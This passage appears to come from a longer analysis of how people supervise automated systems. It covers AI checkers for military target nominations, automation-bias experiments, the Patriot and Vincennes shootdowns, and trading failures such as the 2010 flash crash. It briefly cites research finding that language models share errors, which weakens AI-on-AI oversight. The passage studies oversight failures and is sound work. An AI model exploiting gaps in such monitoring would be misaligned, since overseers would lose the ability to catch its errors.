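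A checker that sorts the cases could save much more. Suppose an AI checker examines all 1,000 nominations, flags 60 per cent of the 50 wrong ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 950 correct ones, making about 78 flags. The cell's 240 hours would allow three hours for each flag, enough to call an analyst or wait for new footage. If the cell spent half its hours on the flagged cases, each would get an hour and a half, and the rest would still get nearly eight minutes each. The food-aid simulation supports combining the two kinds of review, because the AI there found only certain kinds of error, while ordinary review could correct the others. Where both methods reached the target, review guided by risk alone typically required 4.2 times the resources of the combination, even when each flag took ten minutes to check.

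Naito objects that a fallible checker must itself be checked, so a person who relies on an unverified one certifies what nobody has reviewed. He is right about unverified checkers, but people can verify one without repeating every check. They can measure how often it misses errors on a sample of cases whose correct answers they have established independently, as a laboratory does with a medical test.

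It is more important that the checker use different data from the targeting software and make different mistakes. If it reads the same database, it will miss the 20 errors that come from the false entry. Different data may not be enough if the two systems tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, though some of the agreement may come from answers that had leaked into the training data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that shared errors are more common among accurate models and among those with the same developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes grow more similar as the models become more capable. None of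 these papers tested targeting software, which may combine very different kinds of model, but their findings mean that a buyer cannot assume two products are independent just because they have different names.

The value of a second checker depends on whether it catches errors that human reviewers miss. If the reviewers catch 60 per cent of 50 errors, 20 remain. A checker that independently catches 60 per cent of those leaves eight, but one that misses whatever the humans miss leaves all 20, and its approval may make everybody more confident.

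Someone must also have the authority to delay a strike when the checker objects, and the army must not use all the time it saves to approve more targets. Competition makes the second condition hard to meet. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) modelled two AI firms and found that, under one assumption about how risk grows, both firms could still race even if safety work advanced almost as fast as development. Similarly, two armies might remain as hurried as before even if their checking improved.

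An army that wants to skip human review for some class of target needs a great deal of evidence. *Counting the Bandages* gives a rule of thumb that the number of audits needed, all without an error, is three divided by the highest acceptable error rate. For a rate of one in a thousand, the army needs 3,000 clean audits, each of which has to establish who or what was at the location. The enemy can make the result obsolete by changing phones, and then the audits have to start again.

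## Experiments on people who supervise machines

Since the 1990s, psychologists have measured how many of a machine's errors people catch, mostly in experiments with students at simulators. They call relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants *automation bias*. A person who follows wrong advice makes a commission error, and one who fails to act because the machine gave no warning makes an omission error. An officer who approves target nominations can make both, since she may accept the wrong man as a target, or may not check for a target's family because the software raised no concern about civilians. People can also reject advice that would have improved their decision, which psychologists call *algorithm aversion*.

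### The flight simulator studies

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who flew a simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marker. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to press. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The experimenters told the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right, so the students could have caught every error by checking them.

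Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, catching only about 35 per cent, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82 per cent when it was 94, so a belief that the aid was infallible does not explain why they followed its wrong instructions.

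Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated the gap between the two groups as cause for alarm about modern cockpits. But the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. They got about 11 more right among the 88 events on which the aid worked properly, and about six fewer among the other 12. At these rates, the gains and losses would balance if the aid failed on about a fifth of events. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which is reasonable for a simulator but not for strikes.

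Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research of the following decade in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that experts show the bias as well as novices, that training and instructions do not prevent it, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. They attributed it mainly to how people divide their attention. People who have several things to do shift their attention from a machine that usually works to whatever needs it more, which is sensible most of the time.

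However, inattention cannot be the whole explanation. Later simulator experiments found that some people who followed wrong advice had not checked the other instruments, some had checked and discounted what they saw, and others had looked at the contradictory reading without taking it in. Auditing reviewers by logging which screens they opened would therefore not distinguish an officer who understood the footage from one who merely had it in front of her.

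Expertise provides some protection. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced group chose the right category for 82 per cent of the images when the suggestion was right and for 46 per cent when it was wrong. The least experienced group fell from 80 to 20 per cent. The most experienced radiologists were therefore more than twice as likely to resist a bad suggestion, but they still misclassified more than half of the images when the suggestion was wrong. Experience does not always help, since researchers have also found experienced pilots to be more prone to omission errors.

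### Deference and knowledge of AI

Experiments of this kind rarely had more than a few hundred participants, and few concerned military tasks. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more under a time limit. In most of these they gave an answer, saw a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Respondents read that the adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training. The advice was right or wrong at random.

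Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, people who know a little to overrate their understanding and so trust it too much, and people who know a lot to be aware of its limits. This is a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect. To test it, they scored each person's AI background on a short quiz, how much the person had heard about AI, and whether they had programmed or used it. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the lowest score, rose to 25 per cent at intermediate scores, and fell to 16 per cent for people with the highest.

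The rise is better supported than the fall. If b is the background score, on a scale from 0 to 1, their model has the form

log-odds of changing the answer = constant + 1.289b − 1.547b²

where the constant stands for everything else about the person and the round. This expression is largest at b = 1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. But three quarters of the respondents scored below about 0.31, so most of the data lie on the rising side. The figure of 16 per cent corresponds to a perfect score of 1, which nobody achieved. At 0.86, the highest score in the sample, the same formula gives about 19 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn also plotted simple averages without the model, and these peak much earlier, at a score of around 0.2. It is therefore hard to say how much a person would need to know about AI before her deference began to decline.

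Changing an answer was also not always a mistake, since the advice was right about half the time. A more useful measure is how often the changes were improvements. Horowitz and Kahn found that, among people who had done badly during practice, only about half of the changes made on an algorithm's advice were improvements for those with little AI background, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with the most. This suggests that knowledge of AI helps people decide when to follow advice, even if it does not make them follow it less often.

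Some of the deference was not specific to machines, since the well-tested human analyst changed the most minds. When the adviser was still in training, people preferred the AI to the human.

### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, in which respondents could check the aircraft against a guide.

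| Easier rounds with AI advice | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| All such rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Predicted rate of following, given wrong advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as algorithm aversion | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

The two pairs of figures for following wrong advice have different denominators. Each person did five easier rounds, and four in nine rounds had AI advice, which gives about 1,560 easier rounds with advice for the public and 524 for the cadets. The totals in the table are close to these numbers, so they include the rounds in which the advice was right, about half of the total, where nobody could follow wrong advice. The second pair comes from a regression that used only rounds with wrong advice, so its figures are about twice as high. The second pair is therefore the better measure of what people do when the machine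 is wrong.

Even so, the 8.3 per cent understates how often the cadets let wrong recommendations stand, because it leaves out those who had already made the same mistake as the AI and kept their answer. Cadets got 77 per cent right in practice. If they did as well on their own in the test, then when the advice was wrong, 23 per cent of their answers would have been wrong from the start and another 8 per cent would have become wrong, leaving 69 per cent right. The public got 52 per cent right in practice, so by the same reasoning only about a third of their final answers would have been right. The true figures were probably lower for both groups, because the practice rounds had no time limit. For a supervisor, the final answer matters, because a strike goes ahead whether the software persuaded her or she made the same mistake independently.

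A more serious problem is that the counts of algorithm aversion must include people who had already given the correct answer and kept it when the AI agreed. If about half of the rounds had correct advice (258 for the cadets and 796 for the public), the study counted aversion in roughly nine out of ten of them in both groups. A person can reject correct advice only if her own answer was wrong, and with two possible answers it is not credible that nine in ten were wrong, especially for cadets who had been right 77 per cent of the time in practice. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer, but that does not explain counting people who agreed with the AI.

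This affects their conclusion that whatever protects cadets from following bad advice does not make them more willing to accept good advice, which they inferred from finding no difference in aversion between the groups. If practice scores are again a fair guide, the cadets started with a wrong answer in about 59 of the 258 rounds with correct advice and changed it in 29, so they rejected about half of the good corrections. The public started with a wrong answer in about 382 of their rounds with correct advice and changed it in 78, so they rejected about four in five. This estimate is rough, but it suggests that the cadets may have been better at both resisting bad advice and accepting good advice.

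Why they were better is unclear. Kahn and colleagues credit West Point's training, including its teaching on AI, although they say they cannot prove it. Their regression took account of AI background, attitudes to AI, practice score, age and sex, and the odds that a cadet would follow wrong advice were still about 60 per cent lower. But AI background did not itself predict errors in that regression, which is awkward for an explanation that depends on it. The earlier curve does not settle the matter either. The cadets' average background score was 0.41, which is past the peak in the simple averages but almost exactly at the peak of the fitted curve. (The two studies weighted the parts of the score differently, so neither comparison is exact.)

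A simpler explanation is that only the cadets could do the task. The public got 52 per cent right in practice, barely better than guessing, even with unlimited time and feedback. People who cannot tell the aircraft apart, or are not trying hard, have no reason to prefer their own answer to anyone else's. The regression adjusts for skill and effort only as well as five practice rounds can measure them. The cadets also had more reason to try, because they were future officers and the course gave a small bonus for completing the survey.

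The experiment also does not show that cadets trust AI to the right degree. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in training. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of good calibration, and outside the experiment it would be sensible to give more weight to a tested system. But here the advice was right about half the time under either description, which the cadets could not check, and the best policy was to ignore it. An army that tells its officers that a system has passed extensive tests should therefore expect them to defer to it more, and whether that deference is justified depends on how good the tests were.

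The study has several other limits. It covers only commission errors, because respondents never had to notice anything the AI had missed. Respondents were under no combat stress, and their mistakes had no consequences. The public answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets in 2025. The cadets were American and 72 per cent men, while the public came from nine countries and was 43 per cent men. Fewer than half of the cadets the course director contacted completed the survey.

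### The cadets and the older findings

The cadets followed about 8 per cent of the wrong recommendations, while the students at the flight simulator followed about 65 per cent. Cadets and students are unlikely to differ that much, so most of the gap probably comes from the tasks. The cadets gave their own answer before seeing the advice, had the evidence and a guide in front of them, and had nothing else to do. The students had a joystick to manage, and the aid showed them what to press before they had looked for themselves.

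The aids also differed in quality. Lyell and Coiera (2016) reported in *Automation Bias and Verification Complexity* that people make significantly more of these errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The cadets had ten rounds with an adviser that was right half the time, whereas an officer may have approved several hundred sound nominations before receiving a bad one. The study counts against the view that soldiers will defer to whatever a computer tells them, but because of this difference it does not overturn the older conclusion that much of the bias persists despite expertise and training. A better test would give serving officers an aid that is right 95 per cent of the time, show them its advice before they make their own judgement, and record how they respond when it is wrong.

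Surveys of military personnel mostly measure attitudes. Kahn and colleagues cite two, by Lushenko and Sparrow (2024) on American cadets and by Lushenko (2025) on members of the American military, as evidence that some military groups trust AI in theory but are conservative about how armies should use and oversee it. The West Point cadets fit this description. They were more excited about AI than the public and more worried about its dangers. Slightly more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, whereas the public agreed by a margin of 27 percentage points. Such caution is welcome, but it does not reliably predict behaviour. Skitka's students also underrated their aid, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions.

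### Reviewing face-recognition matches

The same problem arises in surveillance when police or border staff check a face-recognition match before acting on it, and failures of this check have contributed to wrongful arrests. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. Some first saw a label with an earlier decision, attributed to a computer or another person, that the faces did or did not match. The label moved their ratings by about one step on the scale, regardless of the source. In an example from Privacy SOS, an advocacy website, a volunteer who would have chosen "I am not sure" might instead be somewhat certain that the photos show the same person.

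The volunteers could tell different faces apart just as well with the labels as without them, but the labels changed how much resemblance they required before calling two faces a match. The labels affected how the volunteers judged what they saw rather than distracting them from looking, so hiding the label until a reviewer has given her own rating would address the problem more directly than making her look harder.

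Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, studied whether human review makes face-recognition systems more accurate. Participants who saw the decisions of a simulated system that was right more than 90 per cent of the time matched faces much better than they did on their own, but consistently worse than the system alone. They overruled many of its correct decisions and often failed to correct its mistakes, even on the easiest pairs, which people without help got right more than 89 per cent of the time. The same reviewers showed both automation bias and algorithm aversion, so telling them to trust the system less would have reduced one kind of error and increased the other.

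Carragher and Hancock's results would be a good argument for removing the reviewer if accuracy on a single pair of photographs were all that mattered. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives an example in which the human should not intervene. The American navy instructs F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the correct angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely. That computer has all the relevant information, whereas a police officer reviewing a match may know, or can find out, that the man in the database was in prison on the day of the robbery. Carragher and Hancock's participants had only the two faces, which the system compared better than they did. We can therefore learn little from their experiments about what a reviewer with her own source of information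 could add.

Experience with face recognition software does not seem to be enough to make people accurate at using it. White and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested passport officers who used such software every day. The software produced a list of similar faces, and participants had to pick out the right person, if present. The officers did no better than students, and both groups made mistakes about half the time. Specialist facial examiners with extensive training did better by 20 percentage points. As with the cadets, the study cannot separate the effect of training from the effect of selecting people who were good at the task.

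A reviewer may also see very few errors. At a border, nearly everyone's photograph is genuine, and people who rarely encounter an impostor tend to miss the few who come. In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller (2024) found that face recognition helped people with these rare cases but could also bias them. The benefit makes it hard to recommend simply withholding the system's result from the reviewer.

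### Time pressure and the difficulty of checking

Respondents in Horowitz and Kahn's survey were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after AI advice in harder rounds. But these rounds both gave them less time, seven seconds instead of ten, and hid more of the aircraft. It is reasonable to give advice more weight when part of the picture is missing, so this result does not show that time pressure makes people credulous.

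In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2022) gave participants either 4.5 or 9 seconds to search X-ray images of luggage, with or without an automated aid. Having less time led to worse decisions among people who worked without the aid and those who saw its output before inspecting the bag. It did not measurably worsen the decisions of people who inspected the bag before seeing the output. In most conditions, people using the aid still did worse than the aid alone.

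These differences are of a few seconds, in tasks that take a few seconds. They do not show how the share of errors a targeting officer catches would change if the time for each review fell from 14 minutes to 86 seconds. It could fall from 60 to 20 per cent, for example, but no published experiment has measured the change.

The effort of checking may matter more than the time allowed. Lyell and Coiera pointed out that automation bias occurs even in single tasks, including medical ones, although older research had suggested that it appears mainly when people are doing several things at once. They proposed that it occurs in single tasks when the machine's advice is hard to verify. The experiments closest to military work have used easier checks, such as comparing an aircraft's tail with a drawing, which takes a moment. They therefore probably understate the problem for targets that are hard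 to verify. For example, finding out who is carrying a phone now may require several databases and an analyst who is busy with something else.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

In a second experiment, with 144 students who worked alone or in pairs, Skitka tested the remedies that are easiest to write into a procedure. She told some students that they must verify every instruction, and half of the crews saw the word "Verify" on the screen with each one. Neither measure had a significant effect. Adding a second crew member, who was supposed to help with the monitoring but also had arithmetic problems to solve, had no significant effect either.

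Teaching the students about the bias itself did help. They learned that people rely too much on such aids, what kinds of error result, and how to prevent them. Students with this training followed on average 2.59 of six wrong instructions (43 per cent), about a third fewer than the 3.84 followed by those with ordinary training. They missed just as many unannounced events as the others. Training does not prevent automation bias, as Parasuraman and Manzey said, but it can apparently reduce commission errors, and a reduction of a third is worth having from a short briefing.

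Holding people accountable has had mixed results. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that students made fewer errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. When Mosier, Skitka and Heers held professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits accountable, it made no significant difference. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they dealt with the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this only afterwards, so it may just mean that careful pilots tend to feel accountable. In Skitka's first experiment, the students who agreed most strongly that the aid let them offload responsibility also followed its wrong instructions most often. Formal accountability may therefore do little to make an officer more vigilant unless she regards the decision as her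 own, which is harder if she is given a score and thirty seconds to decide. The pilots' reports also need some caution, because they tended to "remember" warning signs that had never appeared. An officer may likewise give an investigator a sincere but wrong account of what she checked.

Another approach is to let people see the machine fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 24 participants to run a simulated process plant and exposed some of them to rare failures of the decision aid during training. These participants later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than the others, though still not completely. A commander could continue this on the job by planting known errors among the real nominations, as airports do when they project images of fictitious weapons onto X-rays of luggage. She would also learn what share of errors her staff catch.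 The planted errors would have to resemble natural ones, or the staff would get better only at spotting planted errors, and the system would need a reliable way to stop any that the staff missed. The training result comes from a small laboratory study and is not evidence about planted errors in a targeting cell.

Several studies have made people decide before they see a machine's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested two kinds of design with 199 people. One kind simply showed them an AI's recommendation and explanation, and the other made them decide first, wait, or ask for the advice. The second kind reduced overreliance without eliminating it, and people liked the most effective designs least. Rieger and Manzey's luggage experiments also favour letting the human look first. Research on face matching supports this too, because combining a person's judgment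 with an algorithm's can bring large gains when the two are independent. In the West Point study, every respondent answered before seeing the advice, so the study cannot show how much that order helped.

Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti (2025), which found that designs work best when they make users engage critically and verify for themselves, while explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust. But Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had people solve mazes with an AI's help and found that explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard and the explanation made the answer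 much easier to check.

These findings are compatible if an explanation's effect depends on how much work it saves the person checking. A note that the software flagged a man because he often changes phones gives the officer a reason to agree but nothing to verify. A link to the two minutes of footage in which someone leaves the house lets her see whether it is him.

Independent judgment has the best support of these remedies, but it also takes the most time. The officer would have to assess the underlying material before seeing the software's score, and so would do much of the work the software was meant to save. With 14 minutes per nomination, she could perhaps do this for radar stations, but for only a sample of the people nominated, unless her commander cut the number of nominations.

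## Accident investigations and war games

Unlike the experiments, official accident inquiries examine trained crews, real weapons and real deaths. Investigators can often work out, to the second, what a display showed and how people responded. But armed forces convene an inquiry when a crew shoots down the wrong aircraft, and rarely when a crew spots a false alarm and holds its fire. The inquiries can therefore show how supervision fails, but they can't be used to estimate how often it fails.

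### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

The American army's Patriot system classifies objects in the sky using a radar and a computer, and fires missiles at those that look hostile. In semi-automatic mode a crew member must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless somebody stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, a psychologist at the army's research laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, thinks this much automation suited Safeguard because people would have tolerated a high risk of error in a nuclear war. But Patriot operates lower, in airspace full of friendly aircraft.

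In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado returning from Iraq began its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading towards them. The crew sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired. Their missile killed both men on board the Tornado. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had complied with their rules of engagement.

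The British board of inquiry found that the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world, and thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery had no codes for a second, unencrypted challenge that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the battery could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery.

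The computer already counted a missing reply among its reasons for classifying an object as hostile, so the crew's challenge repeated the same evidence instead of providing an independent check. The second set of codes or headquarters' picture of the airspace might have exposed the mistake. Waiting might have done so too, since the board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But a crew that waits when the missile is real may die, and the army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. These soldiers formally made the decision but had almost no means of making a better one, so they had formal accountability without effective control.

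The second shooting happened after commanders had tried to restore human control. They left the system in automatic mode but ordered units to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone would look again before anything could fire. On 2 April, according to Hawley, interference produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion level ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no missile but detected a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor hit it, killing the pilot.

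Central Command gave a different account. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), it found that two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for a missile and grew more confident because they agreed, and the centre then ordered the launch. In Hawley's account, the safeguard itself caused the launch, because the officer did not know or did not remember what his order would do. Plenty of people were supervising the system in both accounts. An army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight, which Hawley thought unfair. Central Command saw no grounds for disciplinary action.

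The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, described Patriot's operation as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software. It thought that heavy missile attacks would require such a design but that it was a poor match for this war. In 30 days, Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, with eight successes and one probable success, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The two mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft amounted to about one per 20,000 sorties, but to 18 per cent of the 11 engagements American units made, as Hawley (2007) points out in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. That share was high because real threats were rare, which is also why mass surveillance produces so many false alerts. A crew member who had watched the system classify thousands of aircraft correctly had good reason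 to trust it in general, but much less reason to trust it when it classified something as a missile.

Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but Hawley found that this information never reached the crews' training. The army's own board criticised that training for drilling routines instead of exercising judgement. According to an army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air "have atrophied". Bainbridge had predicted this kind of skill loss for process plants. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, tracing succeeds here because responsibility leads back from the crew to the people who had the test results and set the training.

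The Defense Science Board recommended more oversight and control by operators, with new software, displays and training to support it. More control can also weaken a defence. After the second shooting the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, forbade them to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The units shot down no more friendly aircraft, but Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to obtain permission, so the order in effect removed Patriot from combat. Luckily, no more missiles came. Hawley accepts that defence against a large salvo requires near-autonomous operation, because the attack could overwhelm people who had to approve each shot. This kind of mistake can also happen without an automated weapon. In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired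 on it.

### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners and fighters shared. The ship's Aegis combat system combined a long-range radar with computers and displays. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct the seven minutes between the first radar contact and the decision to fire.

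Early in the flight, an operator received a transponder code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and he announced an F-14. The code appeared only once. His equipment did not follow the aircraft automatically, and he had left it pointing at the airfield, so it may have picked up a military plane on the ground. The ship's main radar system recorded only a code of a type that airliners transmit. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else in the room challenged the identification.

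The captain heard about the aircraft about four minutes before he fired. He was busy with the gunboats and a jammed gun. When his air-defence adviser wanted to engage at 20 miles, the captain held off because the ship had no electronic evidence of a fighter. Once the aircraft came within about ten miles, he had less than a minute. A sailor then kept reporting, eventually shouting, that it was descending and speeding up, although the sailor's own console would have shown it climbing. The adviser passed the reports on without looking at his own console, which would also have shown the aircraft climbing. The captain ordered two missiles at nine miles. The airliner was above 13,000 feet and still climbing, and all 290 people on board died.

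Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. The official record does not support this. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking. The sensor data were accurate, but people made the identification. The crew had first labelled the aircraft "unidentified assumed hostile", and General George Crist, in his endorsement to the *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, promised to correct directives that gave every track from Iran a label of this kind. More deference would have favoured the airliner or counted against it depending on whether the crew deferred to the altitude reading or to the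 label.

The 290 people might still have been saved if the crew had believed the altitude reading. Crist, one of the two officers who endorsed the investigation, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Crowe, the other, thought it unlikely to have settled the matter, because the aircraft had come from a military airfield, was heading for the ship and had not answered repeated warnings. Both thought the captain had acted reasonably on the information he had.

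People on the Vincennes trusted each other too much, which counts against the argument that supervisors fail only by trusting machines too much. The adviser explained afterwards that he had no reason to doubt colleagues who had been reliable before. The right information was on board throughout, but it was not where the captain was looking. The large screen in front of him could not show altitude in real time, and he did not normally use his own console. Crowe proposed a display that would mark an aircraft as ascending or descending, and the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Navy would modify its displays. Adding a word to a screen is a simple repair, which supports the view that people can keep control, but it would not have relieved a captain who was fighting two battles at once.

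The tapes also mattered for accountability, because without them the crew's sincere but mistaken memories might have become the official history. The Pentagon first said the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour, outside the air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that the investigation found it was climbing, inside the corridor, at no more than 475 miles an hour. When the findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the sailors had been blamed and not Aegis, much as Elish's theory would predict. But the Navy formally punished nobody, and the Secretary of Defense withdrew a letter of censure to the adviser.

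### Two failures in financial markets

In both of these cases people had about a minute. In some well-documented cases in financial markets they had less, because many traders there use programs to buy and sell. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed the best-known case in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

At 2.32 that afternoon, in an already nervous market, a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and resell within moments, bought many of the contracts and then began trading them back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period,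 these traders exchanged over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. By then the price had fallen by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes.

At 2:45:28, an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to recover. No supervisor could have worked out what was happening within those 14 seconds, let alone persuaded everyone to stop. People had decided beforehand what kind of movement should trigger a pause.

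Individual shares had no comparable pause across all the exchanges, and some did much worse. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those of moments before, some at a cent and others at $100,000. Many trading firms had pauses of their own, after which staff had to decide whether it was safe to continue. Each firm was being prudent, but so many buyers stopped trading that there was almost nobody left to trade with. The comparison between futures and shares is only suggestive, because most shares also recovered within about a quarter of an hour. Economists still argue about how much of the fall the fund manager's program caused. But the episode shows how a pause that applies to everybody differs from one that each party chooses for itself.

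Supervisors at Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, had more time. According to the SEC's order of October 2013, a technician installed new software on seven of eight servers and forgot the last. On the morning of 1 August 2012, customers' orders that reached the eighth server activated an old function that the firm had stopped using in 2003. The function kept sending orders to the market without registering that earlier ones had been filled. It produced more than four million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million.

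In the hour and a half before the market opened, Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody treated such messages as alarms. Once the losses began, engineers guessed that the new software was the cause and removed it from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function on those servers too. The supervisors had the authority to intervene and 45 minutes in which to do it, but they made things worse because they did not understand what the system was doing. Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but the limit was not connected to the software that sent the orders.

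After the 2010 crash the SEC approved a five-minute pause for shares that moved by 10 per cent within five minutes, and later replaced it with price bands outside which a share cannot trade. Such circuit breakers can cause problems too. On 24 August 2015 there were 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds, which made the funds difficult to value. A market-wide breaker that China introduced in January 2016 ended trading early on two of its first four days, apparently in part because investors hurried to sell before trading stopped. The authorities then suspended it.

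An exchange can impose a pause because every trade passes through its computers and traders accept its rules in return for access. It stops all traders at once, so nobody falls behind, and it can cancel trades afterwards. Armies at war have no equivalent of an exchange, and a side that pauses alone risks being attacked while it waits. This fear underlies the two-player model of speed. Within one side, an authority can impose a pause, as the Air Force did when it ordered the Patriot batteries to halt. Keeping the launchers on standby was also a sort of circuit breaker, but according to Hawley, a routine instruction took them off standby.

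### The flash-war analogy

Paul Scharre, who helped establish the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, applied the lesson to armed conflict in *Army of None* (2018).

1. Rival states let machines respond to threats without waiting for a person, because waiting is dangerous.
2. Each keeps its machines' rules secret, so neither can test beforehand how the two systems will behave together.
3. After an accident or a misreading one machine responds, the other responds to that, and the exchange grows before people understand it.
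4. No referee can stop both sides.

The result would be a "flash war" that neither government had chosen. The second step deserves more attention than it usually gets, because even two careful states with well-tested weapons could not rule out a bad interaction between those weapons.

The analogy is weaker here because military events usually move more slowly than trading. A trading program can send thousands of orders a second at almost no cost, whereas a military has a limited number of missiles. Its ships and aircraft take minutes or hours to arrive, which usually leaves time for a telephone call. Cyber operations and drone swarms already at close range are more like a market.

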